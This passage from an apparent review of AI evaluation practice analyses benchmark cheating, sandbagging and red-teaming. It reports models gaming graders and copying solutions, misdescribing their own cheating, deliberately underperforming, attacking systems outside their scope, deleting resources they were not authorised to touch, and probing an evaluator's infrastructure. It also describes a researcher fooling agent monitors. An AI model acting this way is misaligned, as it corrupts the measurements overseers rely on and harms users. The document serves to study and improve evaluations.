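These results are good evidence that a poor score under ordinary prompting does not show that a model lacks an ability, and that evaluators who have access to fine-tuning should try it. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning would expose an ability that a model hides for some other reason, because the researchers created the lock through training, and further training may be unusually good at removing it. The researchers acknowledge that their models differ from models in which such failures might arise naturally.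 A technique that cannot remove an artificial lock is probably unreliable, but one that can may still fail elsewhere.

Later experiments studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. But on a set of 50 software engineering tasks, Sol did no worse even when told to, so the ability to underperform varies with the model and the task. OpenAI also searched the records of these tests for signs of sandbagging and concluded that it would probably not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

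The drop in accuracy shows that the models can hold back when instructed to, but it doesn't show that they do so unprompted. Evaluators can also undo this drop just by removing the instruction. Recognising sandbagging is harder when they don't know the true score. In 2025, AISI tested ten detection methods for this problem in what it calls an auditing game. Until detection is more dependable, a developer who wants to claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability has good reason to fine-tune the model as well as prompt it.

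### Tests with safeguards off

Evaluators can remove two kinds of safeguard, classifiers and refusals. A classifier is a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests or outputs, so switching it off doesn't change the model. Refusals are part of the model's behaviour, so removing them usually means testing a different version of the model, which OpenAI calls "helpful-only".

AISI switched off the classifiers for its pre-release test of Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates AISI published on 28 September. Astra completed an attack on simulated software outside the exercise in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. OpenAI's system card gives 12% for Astra. The two Astra figures probably cover different sets of runs, which is a reason not to treat either as the model's general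 rate.

The results support the claims that Astra, without its filters, will sometimes go beyond its instructions in this way, and that it did so more often than two earlier models in AISI's simulations. Leaving the classifiers on could have hidden this, because a blocked attempt shows little about how far the model would have gone.

Tests run without the filters used in the public version do not show how often that version would cause harm, because the rate of harm also depends on how often the filters fail. If a model attempted something harmful in 10% of runs and the filters missed one attempt in 50, harm would follow in 0.2% of runs. AISI noted that OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block the behaviour AISI saw, but the test did not measure how often those safeguards work.

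The 29.2% figure also doesn't measure how often Astra would do this in ordinary work. AISI modelled the exercises on recent incidents and made them difficult. Other AI models simulated every tool's replies, and Astra often considered in its written reasoning that the environment might not be real. If it attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence about real situations. But as OpenAI points out, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. The possibility that Astra noticed the simulation therefore weakens the evidence but doesn't eliminate it.

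Refusals can distort a capability score even when the filters are off. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, which is below the baseline. When OpenAI counted every refusal or incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90.00%, which is above it.

The two percentages correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, so Astra refused 16 questions. Counting them all as correct gives a cautious upper limit. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its own scores. Here that method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, but it assumes the refused questions are no harder than the rest. If Astra could only have guessed at them, with four options each, it would have got about four more right and scored 70%. The adjustment alone is therefore not enough to determine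 whether the model reaches the expert level.

Removing a model's refusals does not always raise its score. On the protein test, OpenAI's helpful-only version, which was trained not to refuse, scored 0.35, against 0.40 for the ordinary model. On another biology test it scored 0.45, against 0.42. These small differences may be chance, or the training that removed the refusals may have affected other abilities. OpenAI reports the higher of the two scores, which is reasonable when the aim is to avoid underestimating a danger.

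### Hints and human intervention

When a model succeeds after a hint, the result shows that it can do the task once someone has supplied a step. This can be useful to know, especially if the people who might misuse the model could supply the step themselves. Evaluators should therefore record successes with hints separately from unaided successes.

One way to account for hints in a score is to give partial credit. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks alone, 25 more after one hint and 20 more after two. With half credit for one hint and a quarter for two, it scores 47.5%. A model that solved 47 or 48 tasks alone and gained nothing from hints would get about the same score, though it would be much more dangerous without supervision and less useful to a skilled partner. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by publishing the three counts separately. They should also give the model a second attempt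 without a hint, since some of the apparent benefit of a hint may come from trying again.

OpenAI reports guided and unguided results separately for OAI-repo Sabotage v2, which tests whether a model can secretly carry out a forbidden side task in a simulated copy of the company's systems. The model gets step-by-step instructions for the side task in the guided version, but only the goal in the unguided version, so it has to work out a method. A combined score would have mixed the ability to devise a plan with the ability to carry one out. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at hiding its actions from a monitor that read only its reasoning, particularly in the guided version.

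Partial credit can also reward progress even when the model gets no hints. ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws, checks for 16 capabilities on the way to full control of a program. A model that demonstrates eight of them on a problem gets half marks. This separates a model that almost succeeds from one that gets nowhere. But a reader cannot tell from the average alone whether a model half-solved every problem or fully solved half of them.

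Evaluators sometimes help the tested system by accident. In the Zero Energy test, a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no login details. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. These results are evidence of what the models could do from inside the network, but much weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately, which would show how much the extra access helped.

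The network was also easier to attack than most real targets in some ways. Help Net Security notes that no security team responded to the attack and that AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons. However, the models had less help than a real attacker might give them. AISI said a person steering the agent could improve the results, but it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

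Even a brief reply during a test can affect what a model does. In AISI's September test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking something outside the exercise. Help Net Security reports that Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The reply realistically imitated an inattentive user, so the test is evidence of how Astra behaves under weak supervision. AISI would have to repeat the test with a reply that denies permission to find out whether Astra respects a clear refusal.

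## Evaluation records: help that models take without permission

A model with tools can find help that nobody offered it. Evaluators can seldom detect this from scores, since a copied answer can get the same score as an honest one, so they look for it in the transcripts.

In December 2025, CAISI published a review of transcripts that it had collected earlier for other purposes. AI reviewers flagged suspicious runs, and people checked every case of successful cheating. Hamin and Edelman report how often models succeeded by cheating on three benchmarks:

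| Benchmark | What the models did | Kind of cheating | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code, with the bug already fixed | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests would pass | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the target without using the specified flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

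These figures are minimums, because the reviewers may have missed cases. They also combine models that behaved differently. On Cybench's 40 puzzles, GPT-5 succeeded three times by using an online answer and OpenAI's older o3 did so once, while CAISI found no such success among the Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba models it checked. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each attempted 498 bugs once. Only o3 based successful fixes on a later version of the code, in two cases, and only o4-mini, another OpenAI model, passed by gaming the tests, in five. Those five cases are 0.2% of all runs but 1% of o4-mini's.

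How much copied flags raise a score depends on how many times the model tried each puzzle. Three copied flags would add 7.5 percentage points to a Cybench score if the model tried each puzzle once, but only 0.75 points if it tried each one ten times. CAISI gave different models different numbers of attempts, and it warns against drawing firm conclusions about any model from its counts.

The high rate on CVE-Bench probably has more to do with the tasks. The scoring program checks whether the target server shows a particular effect, such as going offline. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI found ways to cause the effect without exploiting the intended flaw, and several used the same loopholes. CAISI's analysis covers only 15 tasks, so a loophole in one task would produce a rate of 6.7% by itself if every model used it every time. Flooding a server until it stops responding takes much less skill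 than exploiting a specific flaw, so counting it as a success would overstate what the model can do.

### Attempts that failed

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in CAISI's Cybench analysis tried at least once to guess a flag from clues in the puzzle's description. Some did so in most of their runs, but none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited the files that test their repairs, but this had no effect because the benchmark restores those files before scoring.

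Some of these cases are weak evidence of bad conduct. Guessing at an answer, for example, is not necessarily cheating. CAISI also lists cases where models weakened their own practice copy of the software they were attacking, which had no effect on the real target. CAISI presumes that the models were trying to change the target, but a model that had confused the two copies would do the same thing.

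The failed attempts left the scores unchanged only because the defences worked. If SWE-bench Verified did not restore its test files, some of the same edits might have counted as successful repairs. The rate of successful cheating therefore depends on both the model and how well the evaluators built the test.

### Changing the rules

After the review, CAISI changed both what models can access during a test and the instructions they receive. Its coding tests now run fully offline. In its cyber tests, models may install software packages and visit a list of approved sites. CAISI set different rules because it had seen models use the internet mostly to install packages, but in cyber tests also to consult manuals and similar references. Evaluators can supply the packages for a coding test in advance, so a model should lose little by working offline.

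An offline test can still leak its answers. CAISI discovered that a configuration file in Cybench contained a flag and that models had found it. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Opus 4 sometimes looked at later changes in a project's stored history, though CAISI never saw it read the official fix. Evaluators have to remove such material before the test starts.

The old CVE-Bench prompt told models to use only the information provided and warned that they would "fail the interview" if they looked up more. The new prompt allows models to download the source code and requires them to exploit the specified flaw. If they achieve the required effect another way, the task ends and the attempt counts as a failure. CAISI now puts rules in labelled blocks and keeps hints out of them. The clearer prompts also reduced false alarms from its AI reviewers.

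The old ban shows how an over-strict rule can distort a result. Suppose two equally skilled models would each solve 60% of the tasks after reading the source code but 40% without it. If the prompt forbids all lookups and nobody enforces the ban, an obedient model scores 40% and a disobedient one scores 60%. The gap measures obedience, but the evaluators will probably report it as a difference in hacking skill. If they do enforce the ban, both models score 40%, which understates what either could do for a real attacker. CAISI therefore advises evaluators to state exactly the rules they intend to enforce, and then to enforce them.

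Developers who want to know how a product will perform for customers have more to lose by cutting off the internet. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how the AI developer Poolside became suspicious when the score of a model in training jumped by 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a related coding benchmark. The new score, about 64%, would have topped the public leaderboard. The model had found the official fixes in the projects' stored history. When Poolside removed them, agents looked for the fixes on the code-sharing site GitHub, and when Poolside blocked GitHub, they searched elsewhere.

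Blocking GitHub also interfered with setting up and scoring the tests, and it stopped agents from reading other projects' code even when they had a legitimate reason to. Blocking internet access completely would have made tasks that require downloads impossible. It would also have removed web search, which Poolside regards as vital to what its customers use. CAISI's offline rule suits a claim about repairing code without search. Poolside wants to make a claim about agents that can search, so it has to rely more on instructions and on reviewing transcripts.

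### AISI's count of attempts

In July 2026, AISI published a study of how often models attempt to cheat in its hacking tests, whether or not they succeed. AISI applied its definition of cheating to each test's scope and rules, and did not prompt any model to cheat.

An AI monitor read the reasoning and actions in each run, and labelled both the whole run and the individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It also tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how many cases it missed. AISI describes the resulting rates as lower bounds, which is reasonable if the monitor flagged few runs by mistake.

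Every model attempted to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs. If those runs were independent, its sampling error would be about three percentage points either way, so the order of the three OpenAI models may be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is probably real, at least on these tasks.

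AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and concludes that the details of each model's training matter a great deal. That is plausible, but five models from two companies are too few to separate the effect of training from that of capability. AISI also points out that cheating could become more dangerous as models improve, even if its rate stays constant, because they may find shortcuts that do more damage and are harder to detect.

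The models searched for solutions online, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software for answers. In the most serious case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually set off a security alert when it tried to get into AISI's own evaluation infrastructure. AISI reports no damage or leak, but says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. Because the model could find only shortcuts in an impossible task, the case is poor evidence of how often models behave like this, but better evidence of how far a model may go when it is stuck.

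Cheating should affect AISI's published capability scores less than the attempt rates suggest, because staff read the transcripts by hand before publication. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those scores. But manual review slows the work, and AISI expects it to become less reliable as models improve.

### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

The simplest check would be to ask the model whether it did anything prohibited. AISI tried this, and the models did not consistently report what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often described it as allowed. AISI thinks this may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding.

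This seems to conflict with METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), which reported that earlier models knew users did not want such behaviour and disavowed it when asked. Both findings may be right, because a model can reject a strategy in general and still describe its own use of it as acceptable, as people do. The models and tasks also differed.

A model's written reasoning is more informative than its later account, but it has large gaps. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases.

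These gaps would distort a comparison between the two models. Suppose an evaluator read only the reasoning, and each cheating run contained one case. The evaluator could find at most 60% of Sol's cheating runs and 13% of Opus 4.7's, giving rates of about 7.6% and 1.2%. Sol would seem to cheat about six times as often as Opus 4.7, although the monitor that also read the models' actions found rates of 12.6% and 9.1%.

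A model's reasoning is still useful evidence when it mentions the cheating. AISI found cases where a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Such reasoning is fairly strong evidence that the model did not misunderstand, and the action alone would not provide that evidence. But reasoning that doesn't mention cheating is very weak evidence that a model behaved properly, as is a denial afterwards.

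### Three ways to score a run in which the model cheated

After evaluators find cheating, they have to decide what to do about the score. CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs when violations are rare. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation in which violations were so common that the result depended on how they were handled.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which has to do with the difficulty of tasks and not with how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a human expert, then has the model attempt each task six times. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

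p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the human time, β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted chance of success is one half.

Software and people look for cheating in the runs, and several human reviewers then examine whatever has raised suspicion. METR's usual practice is to count cheating as failure. It found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same basic harness. In one task, for example, Sol obtained hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways:

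| Treatment of cheating runs | Assumption about the model's ability | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | It would have failed without cheating | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | Its other runs show how it would have done | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | It would have succeeded without cheating | Over 270 hours | — |

If a claim is about the work a model delivers, it is natural to count a cheating run as a failure, because the run did not produce a proper solution. A claim about ability, however, requires a guess about what the model would have done without cheating. A model that copied an answer might have been able to work it out, in which case scoring the run as a failure understates its ability.

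Counting the run as a success assumes the opposite. Finding a loophole shows skill, but not the same skill as completing a long software task, and it may not carry over to real work, where there is usually no hidden answer to find.

Discarding the runs in which a model cheated can bias its measured success rate, because doing so assumes that those runs were otherwise like the rest. Suppose that in six runs at a difficult task, a model succeeds honestly once, fails honestly once and cheats four times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 83% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluators discard the four runs. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, most of the four would have been honest failures, and 50% is too high. If it cheats to save effort on tasks it could do, 50% may be too low. Evaluators cannot tell from the transcripts which is the case, because the model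 did not make an honest attempt in those four runs.

Discarding the cheating runs also removes a task altogether if all six of its runs involved cheating. METR lost all its data on several of its most informative long tasks this way. The remaining data came mostly from shorter tasks, and METR had to estimate from those how the model would do on longer ones. This is the main reason the interval for the estimate without the cheating runs extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

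When a model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, small differences in the data produce large differences in the estimated time horizon. Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. A curve through those two points puts the time horizon at about 10 hours. If counting the cheating as success raises the second figure to 70%, the horizon becomes about 91 hours, nearly six times as long as the longest task in the example. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and both of the higher estimates for Sol exceed that limit.

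The 11.3-hour estimate is below that limit, but METR does not consider it robust either. It depends on how completely METR detected the cheating, and it assumes that Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly. Any cheating that METR missed is still counted as honest success, so the true figure could fall below the range of 11.3 to 270 hours.

METR also thinks that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. The gap between the estimates is therefore partly due to the test. The news site Transformer's headline, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, is a fair summary as long as readers remember that it refers to the model's performance on these particular tasks.

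METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI supplied. These suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report. METR's conclusion is plausible, but little of the evidence for it came from METR's own measurement.

Evaluators could replace the guess with data by closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested two such repairs on agents that train small machine-learning models. One repair computed the score with a protected copy of the scoring code, and the other blocked access to the test data during training. Against scripted attacks, each repair stopped only the kind of cheating it was designed for, and using them together stopped both kinds.

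Without a script, the agents tampered with the scoring code in half of the runs, but the protected copy kept this from affecting any score. The protected copy made the median run 25–31% slower. The 50% rate is poor evidence about current models, because the experiment used only two fairly weak ones and counted any edit to the scoring file as tampering. The rate was also the same for both models, and each ran equally often in two agent designs, so one design may have edited the file every time and the other never. The evidence that the repairs work is stronger, since it doesn't depend on how often the agents cheat.

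### Harnesses that supply the answers

Sometimes the model gets the answer from the people who built its harness. This can happen on public leaderboards, where companies submit agents that combine their own software with a model, often somebody else's. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through the command line. Its *Leaderboard integrity update* describes several submissions that gave agents an improper advantage.

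OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, OB-1. Terminal-Bench removed the agent from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, came with the files that Terminal-Bench uses to test each solution. QuantFlow said it had included them by accident when adapting its software for the submission. Terminal-Bench removed Pilot too, but invited QuantFlow to submit again.

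The scores are worthless whether or not the builder meant to cheat, because an agent that has the answers or the tests can score well without the ability the benchmark measures. Intent matters in deciding whether to give the builder another chance, but it is harder to establish. OpenBlock, for example, said it did not know that changing the time limits in an earlier submission was against the rules.

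If a harness gives a model a solution along with the task, the model bears little responsibility for using it, because the instructions may seem to ask for exactly that. The transcript isn't evidence that the model would look for an answer on its own. Terminal-Bench uses different terms and penalties for what builders do and what models do. If a builder alters the benchmark or gives the agent information about specific tasks, Terminal-Bench calls it "cheating" and removes the whole submission. If a model exploits a loophole, such as a solution online, Terminal-Bench calls it "reward hacking" and scores only that run as zero.

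ForgeCode's agent shows how help from the builder and help the model takes can overlap. It starts each task by writing a file of notes, and in several runs it downloaded the solution and put it there. The builder designed the note-taking step, but the agent fetched the solution. Terminal-Bench treated this as reward hacking and changed the scores of those runs to zero. The label seems right if the builder only told the agent to gather useful background, but not if the builder wrote the step to find solutions. Evaluators could investigate by running the same model in a plain harness and a different model in ForgeCode's. If the copying happens only in ForgeCode's harness, the builder is the more likely source.

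Builders' help is easier to check than models', because evaluators can inspect the software before it runs. Terminal-Bench has automatic checks for altered settings and depends on its users to report what the checks miss. To catch models that take help without permission, it plans to have an AI judge examine every successful run, and builders will be able to challenge the verdicts.

Harbor, a framework for running agent tests, hosts a set of 1,000 Terminal-Bench runs that uses the same distinction. It labels 469 as cheating through the harness, 373 as reward hacking on the task, 154 as clean and four as refusals. DebugML, a team that has published its own definitions of these patterns, contributed most of the runs. The set exists to test AI judges, so the counts do not show how common either problem is on the leaderboard, though they do show that leaking harnesses are more than a few isolated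 accidents.

### Breaking a rule that nobody stated

If a model copies a walkthrough, its score is invalid even if the instructions never mentioned walkthroughs. Whether the model did anything wrong depends on whether it should have inferred that copying was not allowed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines serious misbehaviour using a standard that would help here. An action meets it if a reasonable user would be unlikely to expect the action and would strongly object to it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others and deleted work on those without asking. The user had not forbidden this, but a reasonable user would not think they had to.

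OpenAI attributes much of Sol's misbehaviour in coding to this kind of permissive reading, in which the model assumes it may do anything the user has not clearly prohibited. Transformer reports serious cases in about one in 400 tasks drawn from the work of OpenAI employees. The problem therefore also occurs outside tests, and an evaluator who excuses every breach of an unstated rule would miss behaviour that matters to users.

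Other breaches are much less clear. In a Terminal-Bench task about computer graphics, Adams and colleagues saw an agent look up similar problems and find a small, well-known program on its author's website. The program resembled the solution but was not a copy of it. Programmers often solve a problem by finding a related one that someone else has solved, and Adams and colleagues do not call this cheating outright. A reasonable evaluator might even have been pleased. Evaluators who wanted the agent to work without such examples needed to tell it so.

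Stating the rule makes it fairer to hold the model responsible and usually reduces cheating. When Poolside told its model not to use solutions from the internet or from the project's history, it cheated less but did not stop. AISI's experiment with GPT-6 Astra also suggests that clearer instructions reduce cheating. If a model keeps breaking a rule after being told about it, that is better evidence about its conduct, although the model may still just be poor at following instructions.

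The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an experiment in which the agents worked together on 71 problems. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that they would get no credit for it, but only the automatic grader enforced the rule. The agents had honestly solved 37 problems in just under an hour when one of them got stuck and found a flaw in the grader. The system added every solution that passed the grader to a library that all the agents could study. One agent's successful trick could become an example for the rest, so the 14% may not represent separate decisions to cheat. To find out how many agents would cheat on their own, the researchers would have to run them without the shared library.

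## Experiments on automated red-teaming

Reviewing old transcripts reveals only the misconduct that occurred in them. To find rarer failures, evaluators have to search for them, and they increasingly use AI because people can write only so many tests. An automated search finds failures with little human effort, but measuring how often they occur requires a different kind of sampling.

### The search loop

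The basic method comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which looked for questions that made a DeepMind chatbot give offensive replies. One language model wrote the questions, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller model classified each answer as offensive or not.

Evaluators begin an automated red-teaming search by defining the harm precisely enough for a judge to recognise it. An AI model generates test situations, the tested system responds, and a classifier or AI judge scores the responses. The search then generates more situations like those that caused, or nearly caused, failures.

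Returning to near failures makes the search efficient, but it also changes what the failure rate measures. When Perez and colleagues gave the question-writing model only a one-line prompt, 3.7% of its 500,000 questions drew an offensive reply from the chatbot. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for drawing such replies, and in the most aggressive setting the rate rose to over 40%, although the chatbot was the same. The model had mostly found a single weakness, since 78% of its questions now contained the same word.

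The researchers could make the questions more varied by penalising the model for straying too far from its original way of writing, but then fewer of the questions succeeded. Varied questions help cover many kinds of failure, while a narrow set of successful ones better imitates a determined attacker, who will keep using whatever works.

The search also tends to miss kinds of offensive reply that the classifier doesn't recognise, because it gets no reward for producing them. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for calling a reply harmful. This causes more false alarms, which people can check, but it also catches failures that nobody would otherwise see.

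### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic's tool *Petri* (2025) applies this loop to longer conversations and to agents. A researcher writes a "seed instruction" describing a situation, such as an AI financial adviser discovering that its owners plan to make it favour risky investments. An AI model called the auditor plays the user, invents tools for the tested system and makes up their output. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. An AI judge then scores the transcript on 36 scales, including deception of users and self-preservation.

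Petri can save a lot of time. Anthropic spent more than an afternoon building one experiment by hand and later recreated it with Petri in about 15 minutes. The comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, because by then the researchers already knew what they wanted to build. People still have to supply the ideas, since Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch.

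In a pilot, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each tested model. Those scores are far from independent, because they all come from the same 111 situations and each transcript was scored five times. Using several judges exposed differences between them. GPT-5, for example, rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did. As an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused its role with the tested system's about 10% of the time.

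Anthropic says the overall scores are "rarely useful in absolute terms", because they average over many situations that weren't designed to elicit the behaviour being measured. A model that deceived the user in all five situations designed to test deception and in none of the other 106 would have an average deception rate of 4.5%, and adding more unrelated situations would lower it further. Comparing models on the same set of situations is more informative. The distinction matters because Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

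Petri is mainly for discovering what a model might do. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool that measures one behaviour researchers have already chosen. One AI agent studies a description of the behaviour, another invents scenarios, a third plays the user and the tools, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. Bloom's "elicitation rate" is the share of transcripts that reach a chosen score, usually 7. The team produced tests of four behaviours for 16 models in a few days.

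To check Bloom, the researchers gave Claude models hidden instructions to display ten quirks, such as flattery, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect strong tendencies, but weaker evidence that it can detect subtle ones, because a model told to flatter people probably does so more obviously than one that picked up the habit in training.

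The team also labelled 40 transcripts by hand. The scores of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the team's, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The team had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying this model's mistakes, so the correlation may be somewhat lower for new behaviours.

Neither check shows that the elicitation rate is the true rate. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody generally knows how common these behaviours are. The rate also depends on which AI plays the user. For one quirk, growing more cheerful as a conversation continues, the instructed and ordinary models differed by only about one point when GPT-5 played the user, but by about six when the other AIs did.

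Rankings of models were more stable, though not completely. In a test of whether four Claude models favoured themselves when judging, the researchers varied the number of example transcripts, the length of the conversation and the evaluating model's reasoning effort. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the resulting rankings was 0.66 across different numbers of examples and 0.63 across different lengths, but only 0.38 across levels of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every version of the test, so that finding is fairly secure, but the order of the other three models is not.

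An auditor can also create the behaviour it is supposed to detect. In some of Petri's early whistleblowing tests, Anthropic wanted to know whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, but the auditor sometimes hinted that the authorities ought to know. The test then measured whether the model acted on the auditor's hints. Such prompting is proper in Bloom's sabotage test, where the model is openly told to pursue a hidden harmful goal, because the researchers want to know whether it can.

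### People and automated attackers

Perez and colleagues compared their generated questions with 2,598 that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier project. Questions from one version of the question-writing model were as varied as the human ones and drew offensive replies as often. However, 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from the trained models and 2.3% of those from the unguided one. People seem to have provoked the chatbot more openly, while the models found more innocent-looking questions that drew offensive replies. The researchers concluded that the two methods complement each other.

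Automated red-teaming can produce far more attacks than people can. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 attacks from a large manual red-teaming project at Anthropic. The unguided model in the DeepMind experiment wrote about 13 times as many questions. But many of a model's questions may be variations on one idea, so their number is a poor measure of how broad the search was.

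The largest comparison comes from Crucible, a public website where people try to make protected AI systems break their rules. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated at least some of their attempts on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Attempts counted as automated if a program sent the queries, even if no AI attacker was involved.

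Mulla and colleagues did not assign users to manual or automated attacks. People who can write a program to attack a challenge may be more skilled or more persistent than those who type a few messages and leave. The classification made this problem worse by treating sessions of ten or fewer queries as manual and sessions of more than 1,000 as automated, so many people who soon gave up would have counted as manual failures. Only about 2% of individual queries succeeded, so a program that could send thousands had many more chances to succeed than a person typing. The 22-point gap is good evidence that persistent users who automated their attacks did well, but weak evidence that automation would help everyone that much.

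The study also found that manual users were often faster when they succeeded, by a factor of 5.2 on some challenges. That comparison excludes everyone who failed, and it may partly reflect that some users try by hand first and write a program only when they get stuck. Purely automated efforts succeeded 76.9% of the time and mixed efforts 63.1%, but for the same reason this is not evidence that human involvement lowers the success rate. Mulla and colleagues, who work for Dreadnode, the company that built Crucible, recommend combining human strategy with automated execution.

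More recent evidence about AI agents as attackers comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a red-teamer needs.

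As part of the same work, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. The researcher took the place of a misbehaving agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, and METR says the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An agent plans in written reasoning that Anthropic can monitor, so METR concluded that fooling the monitors would be very hard for current models.

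The private notes were legitimate help for finding flaws in the monitors, but they would have been illegitimate for measuring what an agent could get away with. METR did not report comparing the researcher with an agent on the same task, so the exercise cannot show how large the gap between them was. The exercise dates from February and March 2026, and newer models may have narrowed the gap. METR lists another exercise for August to October.

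Zhang (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, describes an argument for automation besides cost, which is that it spares people from reading the kind of distressing material that content moderators have to read. But Zhang warns that relying too heavily on automation can take away the control over their work that red-teamers' expertise depends on. Someone who only approves a machine's suggestions may stop noticing the kinds of harm that the machine never suggests.

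A fair experiment would randomly assign red-teamers to work with or without automation on the same system, with equal budgets and the same judge. It would count distinct flaws as well as successful attacks. Suppose people find 30 flaws, an automated search finds 50, and only 10 appear on both lists. Together they have found 70 flaws, and the small overlap suggests that many others remain. If the two methods searched independently and every flaw were equally easy to find, the best estimate of the total would be 30 × 50 / 10, or 150. Those assumptions are rarely true, but the overlap would still be more informative than the two methods' success rates.

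### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Evaluators often summarise red-teaming results as an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons between these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. The rate is usually the share of harmful goals that attackers achieved, not the share of attempts that worked, so a researcher can raise it by allowing more attempts at each goal.

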